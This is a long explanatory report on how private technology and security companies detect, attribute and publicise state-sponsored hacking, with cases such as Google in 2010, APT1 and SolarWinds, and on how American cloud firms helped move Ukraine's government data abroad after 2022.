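# Private technology companies in cyber conflict between states, and whether AI developers will play a similar part

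## Why are private companies on the front line of cyber conflict between states?

In cyber conflict between states, governments use computer networks to spy on, sabotage or influence one another. Private companies own most of those networks and write most of the software that runs on them, so companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the security firm Mandiant (now owned by Google) are involved in the conflict. They find foreign hackers in their customers' systems, work out which government sent them, repair the damage and sometimes cut off the equipment the hackers use. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some also helped defend Ukraine's networks and move government data abroad. Developers of the most powerful AI models may be moving into a similar position.

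The intruders usually belong to state-backed hacking groups, a term that covers a government's own staff, its contractors and outsiders it tolerates. *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Grossman, Kaminska and colleagues, 2023), written after a workshop of officials, academics and industry analysts, reports that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, relies heavily on contractors and politically motivated volunteers as well as its own officers. Such arrangements complicate attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf. Google faced this difficulty in the winter of 2009–10.

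### Google's disclosure of January 2010

In *A new approach to China*, a blog post of 12 January 2010, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that Google had detected an attack on its corporate systems in mid-December and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in businesses from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that this had largely failed because the intruders had reached only two accounts and seen subject lines and details such as the date of creation, but no messages. Google also found that unknown parties had routinely been reading the mail of dozens of other users who campaigned for human rights in China, probably after tricking them into giving up their passwords or planting malicious software on their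 computers. Drummond said the attack on Google came from China but did not accuse the Chinese government.

Two days later The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) described Google's investigation. Its engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected of being the source, where they saw traces of intrusions at at least 33 other companies, including the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Working with American intelligence and law enforcement officials, they then assembled strong evidence that the organisers were on the Chinese mainland. The engineers doubted that anyone but a government could run such a broad operation, but they could not prove that a government was responsible. James Lewis, a Washington analyst who had advised the White House on cybersecurity, thought China was responsible but conceded that the evidence would not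 stand up in court.

That uncertainty kept the Obama administration from going as far in public as Google had. The White House endorsed Google's stand on censorship but did not publicly demand that China investigate, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton raised the matter privately with a Chinese diplomat.

Drummond's post also declared that Google would no longer censor results on its Chinese search engine, Google.cn, as it had done since January 2006 to satisfy Chinese rules. Google (2010) announced on 22 March that it had stopped censoring and was redirecting visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept its research staff on the mainland and planned to keep a sales force there. It stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision, so that nobody would hold its Chinese employees responsible. Chinese officials had told the company that self-censorship was a non-negotiable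 legal requirement. The move angered Beijing, according to a news report of the same day, *Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns move* (2010). Google acknowledged that China could block the Hong Kong site at any time.

Later evidence about the intrusion was of uneven quality. Weintraub (2010), in *Wikileaks*, reported a leaked American diplomatic cable in which a single Chinese contact said that the Politburo, the leadership of the ruling party, had directed it. In 2013 current and former American officials gave a different account of its aim. According to The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013), they said that the intruders had reached a Google database of court orders for the surveillance of Gmail accounts, from which China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching. How much the intruders found out is unclear. Dark Reading's *Google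 Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* quoted a Microsoft official named Aucsmith, who drew on his own company's experience to explain that a spy service wanting to know whether its agents are under suspicion can try to break into either the FBI or the companies that receive the court orders.

A company that discloses an attack also decides how much to reveal. Google's first account did not mention any such database. If the officials were right, the public learned of the theft and the targeting of activists in 2010, but did not learn of the possible damage to American counter-espionage until three years later.

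### What states do to each other through computers

The intrusion at Google was espionage, which states have always practised. Sabotage is the second main aim. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers used a wiper, which is malicious software that destroys data, to disable the modems of Viasat, an American satellite company whose network served Ukrainian users. The attack also cut the connection to wind turbines in Germany. Influence operations try to change what people believe or whom they trust, for example by publishing stolen documents before an election. Grossman and colleagues concluded that these aims have stayed constant in wartime and that computers offer new ways of reaching them. Some governments also steal money, and North Korea funds part of its missile and nuclear programmes this way.

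Nearly all cyber conflict between states happens without a war. General Paul Nakasone led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking arm. In March 2021 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China was still stealing intellectual property and personal data by means that stayed "below the level of armed conflict". In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi had announced an understanding to stop this kind of commercial theft.

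Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett offer the best-known explanation of why cyber conflict between states never stops, which they call cyber persistence theory. Their *Letter to the Editor* (2023) in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* argues that networks put every state in constant contact with every other and the underlying technology keeps changing, so new vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use to break in) keep appearing and no advantage lasts. A state gains security by keeping the initiative, which means finding and closing its own weak points before a rival reaches them and exploiting the rival's. In their theory, deterrence, the threat to retaliate afterwards, works poorly against most intrusions. A reviewer of their book in War on the Rocks explained that the threatened violence is out of proportion to the harm that any one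 intrusion does. Yet small gains add up, and they believe that a state can lose strategically without any armed conflict. They allow that deterrence may still work against a cyber operation as destructive as an armed attack. US Cyber Command, where Goldman works as a strategist, adopted a matching practice called persistent engagement in 2018. Its teams operate continuously against foreign hackers and share what they learn with industry.

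The theory describes recent years well, as even its critics grant. Its prediction that rivals in repeated contact will settle on tacit limits is weaker. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, looked for that result after eight years and found no obvious fall in hostile activity and no stability. One of the steepest drops they know of followed diplomatic pressure on China from 2013 onwards, and Nakasone's testimony suggests that it did not last. Supporters reply, in The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, that the escalation into crises or war that early critics feared has not happened. Other scholars have asked whether cyber conflict is simply a contest between intelligence services, which Fischerkeller and Harknett debated with Joshua Rovner and others in the roundtable *Cyber Conflict as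 an Intelligence Contest*. On any of these views, the contact continues in peacetime, mostly on private property.

### What companies own, see and can change

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2021 that private industry controls most of America's critical infrastructure, as Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reported. Critical infrastructure includes power, water and telephone networks. Many organisations still keep their data on-premises, on servers they run in their own buildings. Others have moved to the public cloud, where they rent computing and storage in a company's data centres, often in another country. An attack on a ministry that uses the public cloud is therefore also an attack on the cloud company's computers. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025), a study of technology companies in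 Ukraine, found that neither governments nor the companies were prepared for the role this dependence gave them once the invasion began.

Companies also write the software that hackers attack. Only the maker of a closed-source program has the source code needed to repair a vulnerability properly, and it can usually send the repair over the internet to every machine that accepts its updates. No government agency has a comparable channel into millions of private computers. That reach also makes the channel valuable to hackers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and customers installed it. Even legitimate updates may not protect machines quickly, because the owner of an on-premises server may put off installing a repair for months.

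Companies are also well placed to spot attacks because their products send back telemetry, which is technical data from customers' machines. Much of it comes from endpoint protection, the software on each computer that detects and blocks malicious code and is updated remotely. An attack that looks like an isolated oddity to one victim can be part of a pattern visible to a company with customers in a hundred countries.

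A case from February 2026 illustrates all these advantages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that spied on telephone companies and governments. An alert on one customer's server led Google's analysts to a hidden program that took its orders from a Google spreadsheet. The program read a command from one cell, carried it out and wrote the results into other cells, so its traffic resembled ordinary office work. Investigators confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries. Google and its partners closed the group's accounts and cloud projects, took over its internet addresses, warned the victims and distributed signatures that other defenders could use to recognise the program.

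Google owned the spreadsheet service, so it could shut down that channel without anyone's permission. But although Google had been tracking the group since 2017, the group had still broken into networks in dozens of countries. The analysts did not learn how the hackers first got in during this campaign, did not directly observe them taking sensitive data, and expected them to try to rebuild.

### What a government agency can see and touch

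Under American law, the NSA and Cyber Command conduct surveillance outside the United States, while the FBI needs a warrant to do so inside it. Nakasone told the senators that foreign hackers exploit this gap by renting capacity from an American internet provider, attacking from there and leaving before a judge can sign a warrant. He called this a blind spot and traced it to the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. He asked for no new powers for his own agencies, and he and Wray looked mainly to partnership with companies.

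A provider needs no warrant to inspect its own servers, though contracts and privacy laws restrict what it may read there. It can see the rented machine while the hacker is still using it, but it might not tell the government. According to The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a 'blind spot' for detecting attacks* (2021), Nakasone spoke of "barriers and disincentives" to sharing such information and suggested that new laws might oblige infrastructure companies to know who their customers are. Google's disclosure in 2010 was unusual. Walker (2022), the company's president of global affairs, recalled that other victims either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them.

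Agencies have means that no company can match. They recruit informants, such as the embassy's contact in Beijing, and intercept messages abroad. They can also prosecute, impose sanctions and, with a court's permission, access privately owned devices. In March 2022 the FBI dismantled Cyclops Blink, a network of hijacked devices under Russian control, before the Russians had used it against American interests. The blind spot is also partly peculiar to the United States. A state that lets its security services watch domestic networks freely has less need for companies to tell it what is happening on them.

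### Four powers, and the state behind the company

Companies in this position have four powers that matter to states. They can publicly attribute an operation, as Mandiant did in 2013 when it tied years of theft to a unit of the Chinese army. They can defend government and private customers by finding intruders and keeping systems running. They can disrupt a hacking group by disabling the accounts, domains or servers it depends on. They can also withhold service or attach conditions to it, as Google did with its censored search engine. Elon Musk did so in Ukraine when he moved to restrict the use of Starlink, his satellite internet service, with drones.

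Each of these companies is subject to the law of its home state, the state where it is based. That state can order a company to hand over data or impose export controls, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or access to foreigners. Companies also often cooperate voluntarily. Within weeks of Google's disclosure, the Washington Post reported that the company was arranging for the NSA to help secure its systems. Neither side had confirmed this when *Grab your tinfoil hats! Google teams up with the NSA* (Weintraub, 2010) relayed the report. In 2022, Walker described Google as a proud American company committed to the defence of democracy. A foreign government could reasonably see such a company as an ally of Washington.

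Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models and share several of these features. Google belongs to both groups. Like the other technology companies, these developers serve customers abroad from data centres they own or rent, can detect some misuse in customers' requests, and can close accounts. They also have a new need to protect their models' abilities, which a rival can partly reproduce by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

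Some observers already regard the largest technology companies as quasi-sovereign, meaning that they have some powers of a state, such as making binding rules or dealing with governments as a party, without being states. Denmark's government, which Schroeder quotes, considers that their economic and political power equals or exceeds that of nation states. *Ukraine one year on*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and calls them owners and rulers of assets that a sovereign state needs in order to function. Comparisons between companies and states often set a company's revenue beside a country's gross domestic product, as Schroeder does. This exaggerates the company's relative size, because revenue includes what it pays to suppliers, while gross domestic product counts only the value added. Control over things that a state cannot replace in a crisis is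 better evidence of a company's power.

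## How do companies work out which state is behind an attack?

Attribution begins with the traces that intruders leave on a victim's computers. A company obtains them when a victim hires its investigators, or when it notices something odd in the telemetry from its own products. The traces include the email that tricked an employee into opening a malicious file, the file itself, the hours the intruder worked and the addresses of the command-and-control servers, from which hackers send orders to the machines they have broken into. Some evidence has usually gone by the time anyone looks, because logs expire and careful intruders delete what they can. The earliest surviving trace may therefore date from long after the break-in.

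### Grouping intrusions and naming the group

Analysts next ask whether the same people carried out several intrusions. An appendix to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) explains how the firm decides. HTRAN, a program that relays traffic through an intermediate computer, was widely available, so finding it on two victims' machines was weak evidence that the same group had attacked both. A custom backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return) was much stronger evidence if nobody had seen it elsewhere, but Mandiant would not usually rely on it alone. The firm assigned two intrusions to one group only when the indicators together showed the link beyond a reasonable doubt.

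Analysts can still mistake two groups for one, or one group for two, because hackers share malicious software, move between teams and sometimes work for several clients. Two groups may also break into the same computer independently.

Intruders can also plant false evidence, known as a false flag. A wiper disabled the organisers' website and wireless network during the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and a company that looked only at this resemblance would have blamed the wrong country. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a hidden header, which records the tools used to build a file, did not match the rest of the code. Someone had copied it from a North Korean program. In 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of Russia's GRU with the attack.

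Each company also sees only part of what a group does. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details from 13,308 public reports spanning two decades. For each of the 100 groups that appeared most often, they pooled the published details of its targets, motives and methods. For the typical group, the best single source supplied less than 30 per cent of the pool, and it took more than 14 sources to approach full coverage. Companies keep some of what they know for paying customers, so the gaps in their knowledge are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a company that has seen a group attack only banks may think its members are thieves when they are spies.

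When a set of intrusions appear to belong together, the company labels the set. Under Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), a set keeps the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", in the early stages of investigation and receives a proper name later. The UNC label stands for a pattern of activity, and the analysts may not know who employs the hackers.

### Linking the group to a state

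Code rarely shows who paid for it, so analysts also consider who could use the stolen information, which language the hackers' computers are set to, and who could afford to keep the operation going for years. They also look for mistakes, such as a personal email address that a hacker reused to register a server. They may be able to identify only the country an attack came from, as Google's engineers did in 2010.

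Many companies then rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, the terms intelligence agencies use. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not a calculated probability. High confidence normally means that several good sources agree, but the judgment can still be wrong. There is no common standard, so two companies may use the same term differently. Companies often name no state at all. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) found that commercial reports tied an operation to a particular state actor with reasonable confidence in only about half of cases.

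### APT1 and Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising intrusions into Western companies, but that there was no way to determine how far it was involved. In February 2013 the firm announced that the group it called APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat") was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, part of the military's signals intelligence service.

Since 2006, Mandiant had found APT1 in the networks of 141 organisations, 115 of them in the United States, across 20 industries. Where the firm could measure it, the group had kept its access for an average of 356 days, and in one case for four years and ten months. The group took blueprints, manufacturing processes, price lists and executives' emails, and it stole 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months.

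The technical evidence pointed to Shanghai. APT1 worked through computers it controlled around the world, and Mandiant observed some of the traffic. Over two years it recorded the hackers logging in to these machines 1,905 times with Remote Desktop, a Microsoft program for operating a distant computer. The program automatically sends the user's keyboard setting, which was simplified Chinese in 1,849 of the sessions. The hackers logged in from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them Chinese. Mandiant also collected 614 addresses from the hackers' use of HTRAN. All were in China, and 613 belonged to four blocks of Shanghai addresses, two of which serve the district of Pudong.

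Unit 61398 had its main buildings in Pudong. Mandiant learned about the unit from public material, including recruitment notices at Chinese universities, academic papers by its staff and a construction contract for a 12-storey headquarters that could hold about 2,000 people. Mandiant also found an internal memo online in which the state-owned company China Telecom discussed giving the unit fibre-optic connections because of their importance for national defence. The unit wanted recruits with good English, and 87 per cent of APT1's victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries.

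Individual hackers had been careless too. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, and the easiest way for the hackers to reach those sites was through the foreign computers they were using for attacks. One hacker, who called himself UglyGorilla, signed his malicious software. In 2004 he asked a professor on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". He had registered there with the same email address he later used for an attack domain. On another site he gave his real name as Wang Dong. A second hacker received a verification code from Google on a Shanghai mobile number.

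This evidence firmly places the hackers in Shanghai, but their link to the unit was circumstantial, resting on a match of district, skills, size and mission. The preference for English-speaking victims adds little, since an American security firm is likely to find mostly American victims wherever else a group attacks. Mandiant acknowledged that the rising number of victims it found each year might partly reflect its own growth. It also acknowledged one alternative explanation, that another secret organisation with the same resources and mission was working just outside the unit's gates, though it thought this unlikely. China dismissed the accusation as groundless, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China*.

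Fifteen months later, in May 2014, an American grand jury indicted five officers of the same unit on 31 counts each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The victims were the steelworkers' union and five businesses, including U.S. Steel and Alcoa. One officer allegedly stole designs for pipes from Westinghouse while the company was building nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including correspondence with its lawyers about a trade dispute.

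The indictment, in the copy held by the National Security Archive (2014), identifies one of the five as Wang Dong, also known as UglyGorilla. Prosecutors could obtain evidence that Mandiant could not, so their agreement with the company strengthens the case. But they had been able to read Mandiant's report, so their confirmation is not fully independent. No trial has tested the evidence, because China does not hand over its citizens to American courts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* explains that the charges were also part of a wider American effort to stop industrial espionage by China and establish an international norm against it. China summoned the American ambassador in protest.

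### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

FireEye, a Californian security company, bought Mandiant at the end of 2013. In late 2020 its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee said the phone was not his. On 8 December FireEye announced that hackers working for a state had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences.

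At first the investigators could not tell how the hackers had got in. The earliest signs of the intrusion led them to a server running Orion, a SolarWinds program. The investigators analysed Orion's code and found a backdoor in an update that carried SolarWinds' digital signature, which is supposed to prove that software is genuine. On 13 December FireEye published its findings, with technical details that let other organisations search their own systems.

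About 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed a version with the backdoor. The White House later said that the hackers had then broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They had been active for months without any American agency raising the alarm, partly because they directed the operation from servers inside the United States, a blind spot that General Nakasone described to senators the following March. But Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020. It called in Mandiant, and neither worked out the cause. FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions, found it six months later, after the hackers made a visible mistake while breaking into FireEye itself.

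FireEye, which discovered the operation, called the group UNC2452 and did not name a country. American agencies, which could also draw on secret intelligence, announced in January 2021 that the hackers were probably Russian, and in April the government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### Why companies publish and what governments gain

A company whose own tools have been stolen has strong legal and commercial reasons to disclose the theft. Most attribution reports are voluntary, though, and publishing them carries risks because hackers read them too. Mandiant expected Unit 61398 to change its methods and become harder to follow, and it expected reprisals from China. It published anyway to end doubts about where the intrusions came from and to help other defenders, for whom it released more than 3,000 technical indicators. Mandiant also had a political aim, and its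 report opened with a congressman's call for the United States and its allies to confront Beijing.

Mandiant also had a business motive for publishing. Its paying customers already had the indicators. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe free reports as advertising for the fuller private reports and protection services that companies sell. Buyers cannot easily measure how well a security company will protect them, so an impressive discovery is evidence of skill. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, wrote that the intended result was a "PR-coup".

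Company reports help governments, which find it awkward to accuse another state themselves. Publishing their own evidence may reveal an informant or an intercepted channel, but without it the public has to take their word. Mandiant stated that it had used no classified information, so officials could cite its findings freely. American officials already knew of the group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Byzantine Candor, a code name they had used in secret, among the group's other names. A government can also see how the accused state reacts to a company's report before making an accusation of its own. Outsiders can check some of the company's evidence, such as domain registrations and samples of malicious software, but they usually have to trust the company about its telemetry.

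### Are commercial reports skewed?

Officials and scholars may get a distorted picture of cyber conflict if they learn about it mainly from reports that double as advertising. In October 2018, researchers studying human rights abuses at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab revealed that a customer linked to the Saudi government had put spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Canada. Abdulaziz had been planning a campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after Citizen Lab published its findings.

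Maschmeyer and colleagues tested whether companies neglect threats to civil society, meaning groups such as charities, activists and journalists. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres, and recorded the victims and suspected attackers in each. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of just 22 (about 4 per cent). Only eight followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

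The companies and the independent centres also tended to blame different states. When companies blamed a state for targeting civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88 per cent). The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

These counts cannot show how large the gap is, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The independent centres are not a neutral comparison either, because they specialise in civil society, and Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which supplied much of the data for them. The study's evidence on single groups is more persuasive. The GRU group known as APT28 appeared in 57 commercial reports, and only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36 per cent were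 activists, journalists and similar people. In another case, Trend Micro listed the domain tibetnews.today among the traces of a group's activity but described the group's targets as governments and industry.

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, offered a reasonable defence of the companies to Cybersecurity Dive, saying that a company sometimes has to concentrate on its core mission and the area it knows best. He argued that publicly funded bodies should fill the gap if society finds the result insufficient. Some firms also help civil society groups for free. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that companies don't mean to discriminate when they omit threats to these groups, but they doubt that governments can fill the gap, since state security agencies are often the ones attacking activists.

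Another bias concerns the companies' own governments. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) examined how Western security companies reported on Western hacking operations between 2010 and 2022, and found that both the number and depth of reports declined notably. In the early years, a discovery was mainly good for business. Security companies, including the American firm Symantec, provided much of the public evidence about Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Later, Yoffe and colleagues argue, companies increasingly weighed the geopolitical consequences. By "responsible behavior" they mean balancing corporate interests with national security. A company could defend this approach by pointing out that exposure might ruin an operation against terrorists.

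Suarez-Roman and colleagues note that their own, larger collection does not show this decline. But they measured reporting of all kinds, which can grow while reports on Western operations become rarer. A more innocent explanation is limited telemetry, since Western agencies mostly spy on countries where American security companies have few customers. That would explain a low number of reports more easily than a decline, unless those companies were also losing customers there. Either way, the fact that Western companies rarely report on Western operations is poor evidence that such operations are rare. Chinese companies now publish accusations against American agencies, but these have their own biases.

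Commercial interest can also discourage a company from naming its government's rivals. In a blog post about Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, the technology firm Beeble argued that the more powerful such a company becomes, the more it has to lose by telling the whole truth about China. This argument about incentives does not establish why any particular report left China out.

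The bias in published reports affects conclusions about hacking as a whole, such as which states hack most or whom they attack. It doesn't make an individual attribution wrong. The keyboard settings and Shanghai addresses in the APT1 case, for example, are no weaker as evidence because of it.

### One group, many names

Different companies have called the same hacking group APT1, Comment Crew, Comment Panda and TG-8223. CrowdStrike, an American security company, names groups after animals, with pandas for China and bears for Russia. Since 2023 Microsoft has named them after weather, with typhoons for China and blizzards for Russia. FireEye first called the SolarWinds hackers UNC2452, while CrowdStrike calls them Cozy Bear and Microsoft calls them Midnight Blizzard. A defender who receives warnings from both CrowdStrike and Microsoft has to work out that the warnings concern the same group.

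On 2 June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they would match the names they use for hacking groups, and that they had already done so for more than 80 groups (CrowdStrike, 2025). Microsoft described the result as a reference guide for translating between naming systems, not a single standard. Palo Alto Networks and Google's Mandiant agreed to contribute. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that he hoped many companies would add their analysis to an independent resource, though for the time being the matches would appear in the companies' own blogs and products.

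Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*, an opinion article, welcomed the project but said it didn't go far enough. It argued that the names serve as branding, glamorize hackers and can mislead. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound alike, but Salt Typhoon spies on telephone companies while Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt American infrastructure. The article called for one public naming system and noted that NATO countries use common names for foreign aircraft. CrowdStrike considers a universal standard impractical and perhaps impossible. The main reason, according to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025), is that companies name what they observe, and they observe different things.

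The aircraft comparison is weak because everyone can agree on what counts as one type of aircraft, whereas companies infer hacking groups from partial evidence, and one company's group may include half of another's and part of a third's. The critics have a stronger case when a government or company has identified the organisation behind a group, because writers can then use "Russian military intelligence" instead of "Fancy Bear".

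Progress since 2025 has been modest. In July 2026 Google replaced the two naming systems it had used since buying Mandiant with a new one, which uses "Castle" for Chinese groups and "Relic" for Russian ones. The group that sent commands through a Google spreadsheet, formerly UNC2814, is now Dark Castle. Google kept the old names searchable and linked them to other companies' names, but warned that exact matches are rarely possible. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion* observed that security teams now have one more scheme to follow.

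Suarez-Roman and colleagues had the same difficulty counting groups. They compared five published lists of aliases, including the one from Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and accepted a match only if three lists agreed. That reduced 205 names to 49 groups. Their data still contained 2,722 distinct names, and they could not tell how many belonged to the same hackers.

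## Did moving Ukraine's data to foreign clouds protect it?

In February 2022 the Ukrainian government kept its records on servers in its own buildings, where Russia could destroy them with missiles or data-wiping malware, or seize them by capturing Kyiv. Over the following months American cloud companies helped it copy much of this data to data centres elsewhere in Europe, out of reach of Russian missiles. Whether the copies saved the Ukrainian state, as some of the people involved have claimed, is much less certain. They did not stop hackers from shutting down important state registers in 2024.

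### The law that kept data in Ukraine

Before the war, Ukrainian law required most government data, and some private data, to stay on servers inside the country. Such rules are useful in peacetime because they keep a state's records under its own courts and out of reach of foreign ones, but they also concentrate the records in places an invader can hit. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that a week before the invasion, the government was running entirely on servers in its own buildings.

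On 17 February 2022 Ukraine's parliament passed a law on cloud services. The bill had been pending since December 2019 and received 232 votes (European Business Association, *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services*, 2022). On the same day the country's human rights ombudsman (2022) warned that the law did not settle how personal data in clouds would be protected, because it only referred to an older privacy law that did not deal with clouds properly.

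The law passed in this vote took effect only on 16 September 2022, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, though Microsoft and Amazon both describe the vote as the step that allowed the data to leave. Until then the government relied on wartime permissions, which Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* sets out. On 12 March the Cabinet allowed state and local authorities to put their information systems in clouds outside Ukraine. Three days later parliament allowed backup copies of state registers to be kept abroad until six months after the end of martial law, either on physical media in Ukrainian embassies or in foreign clouds. Officials could not put copies in Russia, in occupied territory or in countries allied with Russia, such as Belarus.

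Amazon's equipment reached Ukraine about two weeks before the Cabinet gave permission for registers to leave the country. Amazon does not say when the first register left, so it is unclear whether any left before the Cabinet gave permission.

### Choosing and copying the registers

On 24 February, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had lunch in London with Ukraine's ambassador, Vadym Prystaiko. They listed the most essential data on paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. The list included the population register, land and property records, tax payments, bank records, education registers and anti-corruption databases. A government that lost these would struggle to establish who its citizens were, what they owned and what they owed. Maxwell pointed out that invaders have often handed land to their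 friends, and a copy of the property records abroad would help the real owners prove their claims later.

Amazon then flew three devices called Snowballs from Dublin to Kraków in Poland, and Ukrainians took them across the border. A Snowball is a rugged, suitcase-sized computer with a large amount of storage. Engineers connect it to an organisation's servers, copy encrypted data onto it and carry it to a data centre, which can be quicker than sending the data over the internet. The devices reached their destinations in Ukraine by early Sunday, less than three days after the lunch. The Los Angeles Times reported that much of the data went over secure networks and that the loaded devices went back to Amazon, but Maxwell declined to tell The Stack, a technology news site, whether they had left Ukraine.

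Each Snowball could hold up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022), so the three could hold up to 240 terabytes. Amazon later reported that it had moved over 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. One full load of the three devices would have been less than 2.4 per cent of that.

Sending the data over the internet was also slow. Ten petabytes is 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second without interruption would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send it. The same line could send 240 terabytes in a little over two days. Most of the data must therefore have travelled over several fast connections, on later shipments of devices, or both.

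But the most important data may have been a small part of the total. A register that held one megabyte on each of 40 million people would take up 40 terabytes, half the capacity of one Snowball. Registers are mostly text, so the first three devices could probably have carried most of the embassy list.

Officials can rebuild a lost register from a backup, but to keep it working without a break, they also need its software running abroad, staff who can log in from wherever they are, and constant updates to the copy. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, did this. Amazon reports that in under 45 days the bank moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data from 3,500 servers in Ukraine, and then ran its operations from the cloud. Sending all of that data over the internet would have required an average of more than 8 gigabits per second. Amazon also describes working public services, such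 as a system that gives citizens remote access to land records.

### How much of the state moved

Microsoft and Amazon counted different things at different times, which is one reason why several figures are in circulation.

| Source and date | Public bodies | Data moved | Value of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2022 | 20 ministries; over 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises | Not given | $107 million in free technology services |
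| Los Angeles Times, December 2022, on Amazon | 27 ministries; 18 universities | 10 petabytes | About $75 million |
| Amazon, page updated April 2023 | 42 government authorities; 24 universities | Over 10 petabytes | Not given |

Microsoft's figures cover ten weeks of work with the Ministry of Digital Transformation and more than 90 officials in charge of digital services across the government. Amazon's figures are harder to date, because its page refers to the fourth month of the conflict, which would be June 2022, but the company updated the page in April 2023. Amazon's 10 petabytes also include data from a large online school and dozens of companies. If PrivatBank's 4 petabytes are part of the total, government bodies and universities supplied at most about 6.

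Ukraine had only about 20 ministries in 2022, so the figure of 27 probably includes other central agencies. Another count, 16 of 17 ministries, has no clear source and conflicts with Microsoft's figure of 20. Adding the two companies' numbers could count some ministries twice, because one ministry could be a customer of both.

None of these counts gives the share of each ministry's systems that moved. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said that more than 100 registers and other information systems were in the cloud, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. In December 2025 the ministry surveyed public bodies that used cloud services. Only 35 per cent of them kept registers or databases in a cloud, and 39 per cent used one for backups and archives, according to the ministry's draft *Concept for the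 Development of Cloud Services in Ukraine for 2026–2031*. These figures do not separate foreign clouds from Ukrainian ones.

### Did the cloud save the Ukrainian state?

Fedorov told an Amazon conference in November 2022 that a decision by the company's leadership had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy". Microsoft reported a Russian missile strike on a government data centre early in the war, which is the best evidence that the danger was real. Microsoft also argues that missiles and data-wiping malware had limited effect on the government's work partly because its data and operations were already spread across the public cloud.

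The main witnesses have an interest in this account. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services, and Fedorov, their customer, was speaking at an Amazon event where he signed a new agreement with the company. The witnesses also know more than anyone else about what happened, so their testimony deserves some weight. But the missile strike alone does not show how much data the government lost, or whether it had other copies elsewhere in Ukraine.

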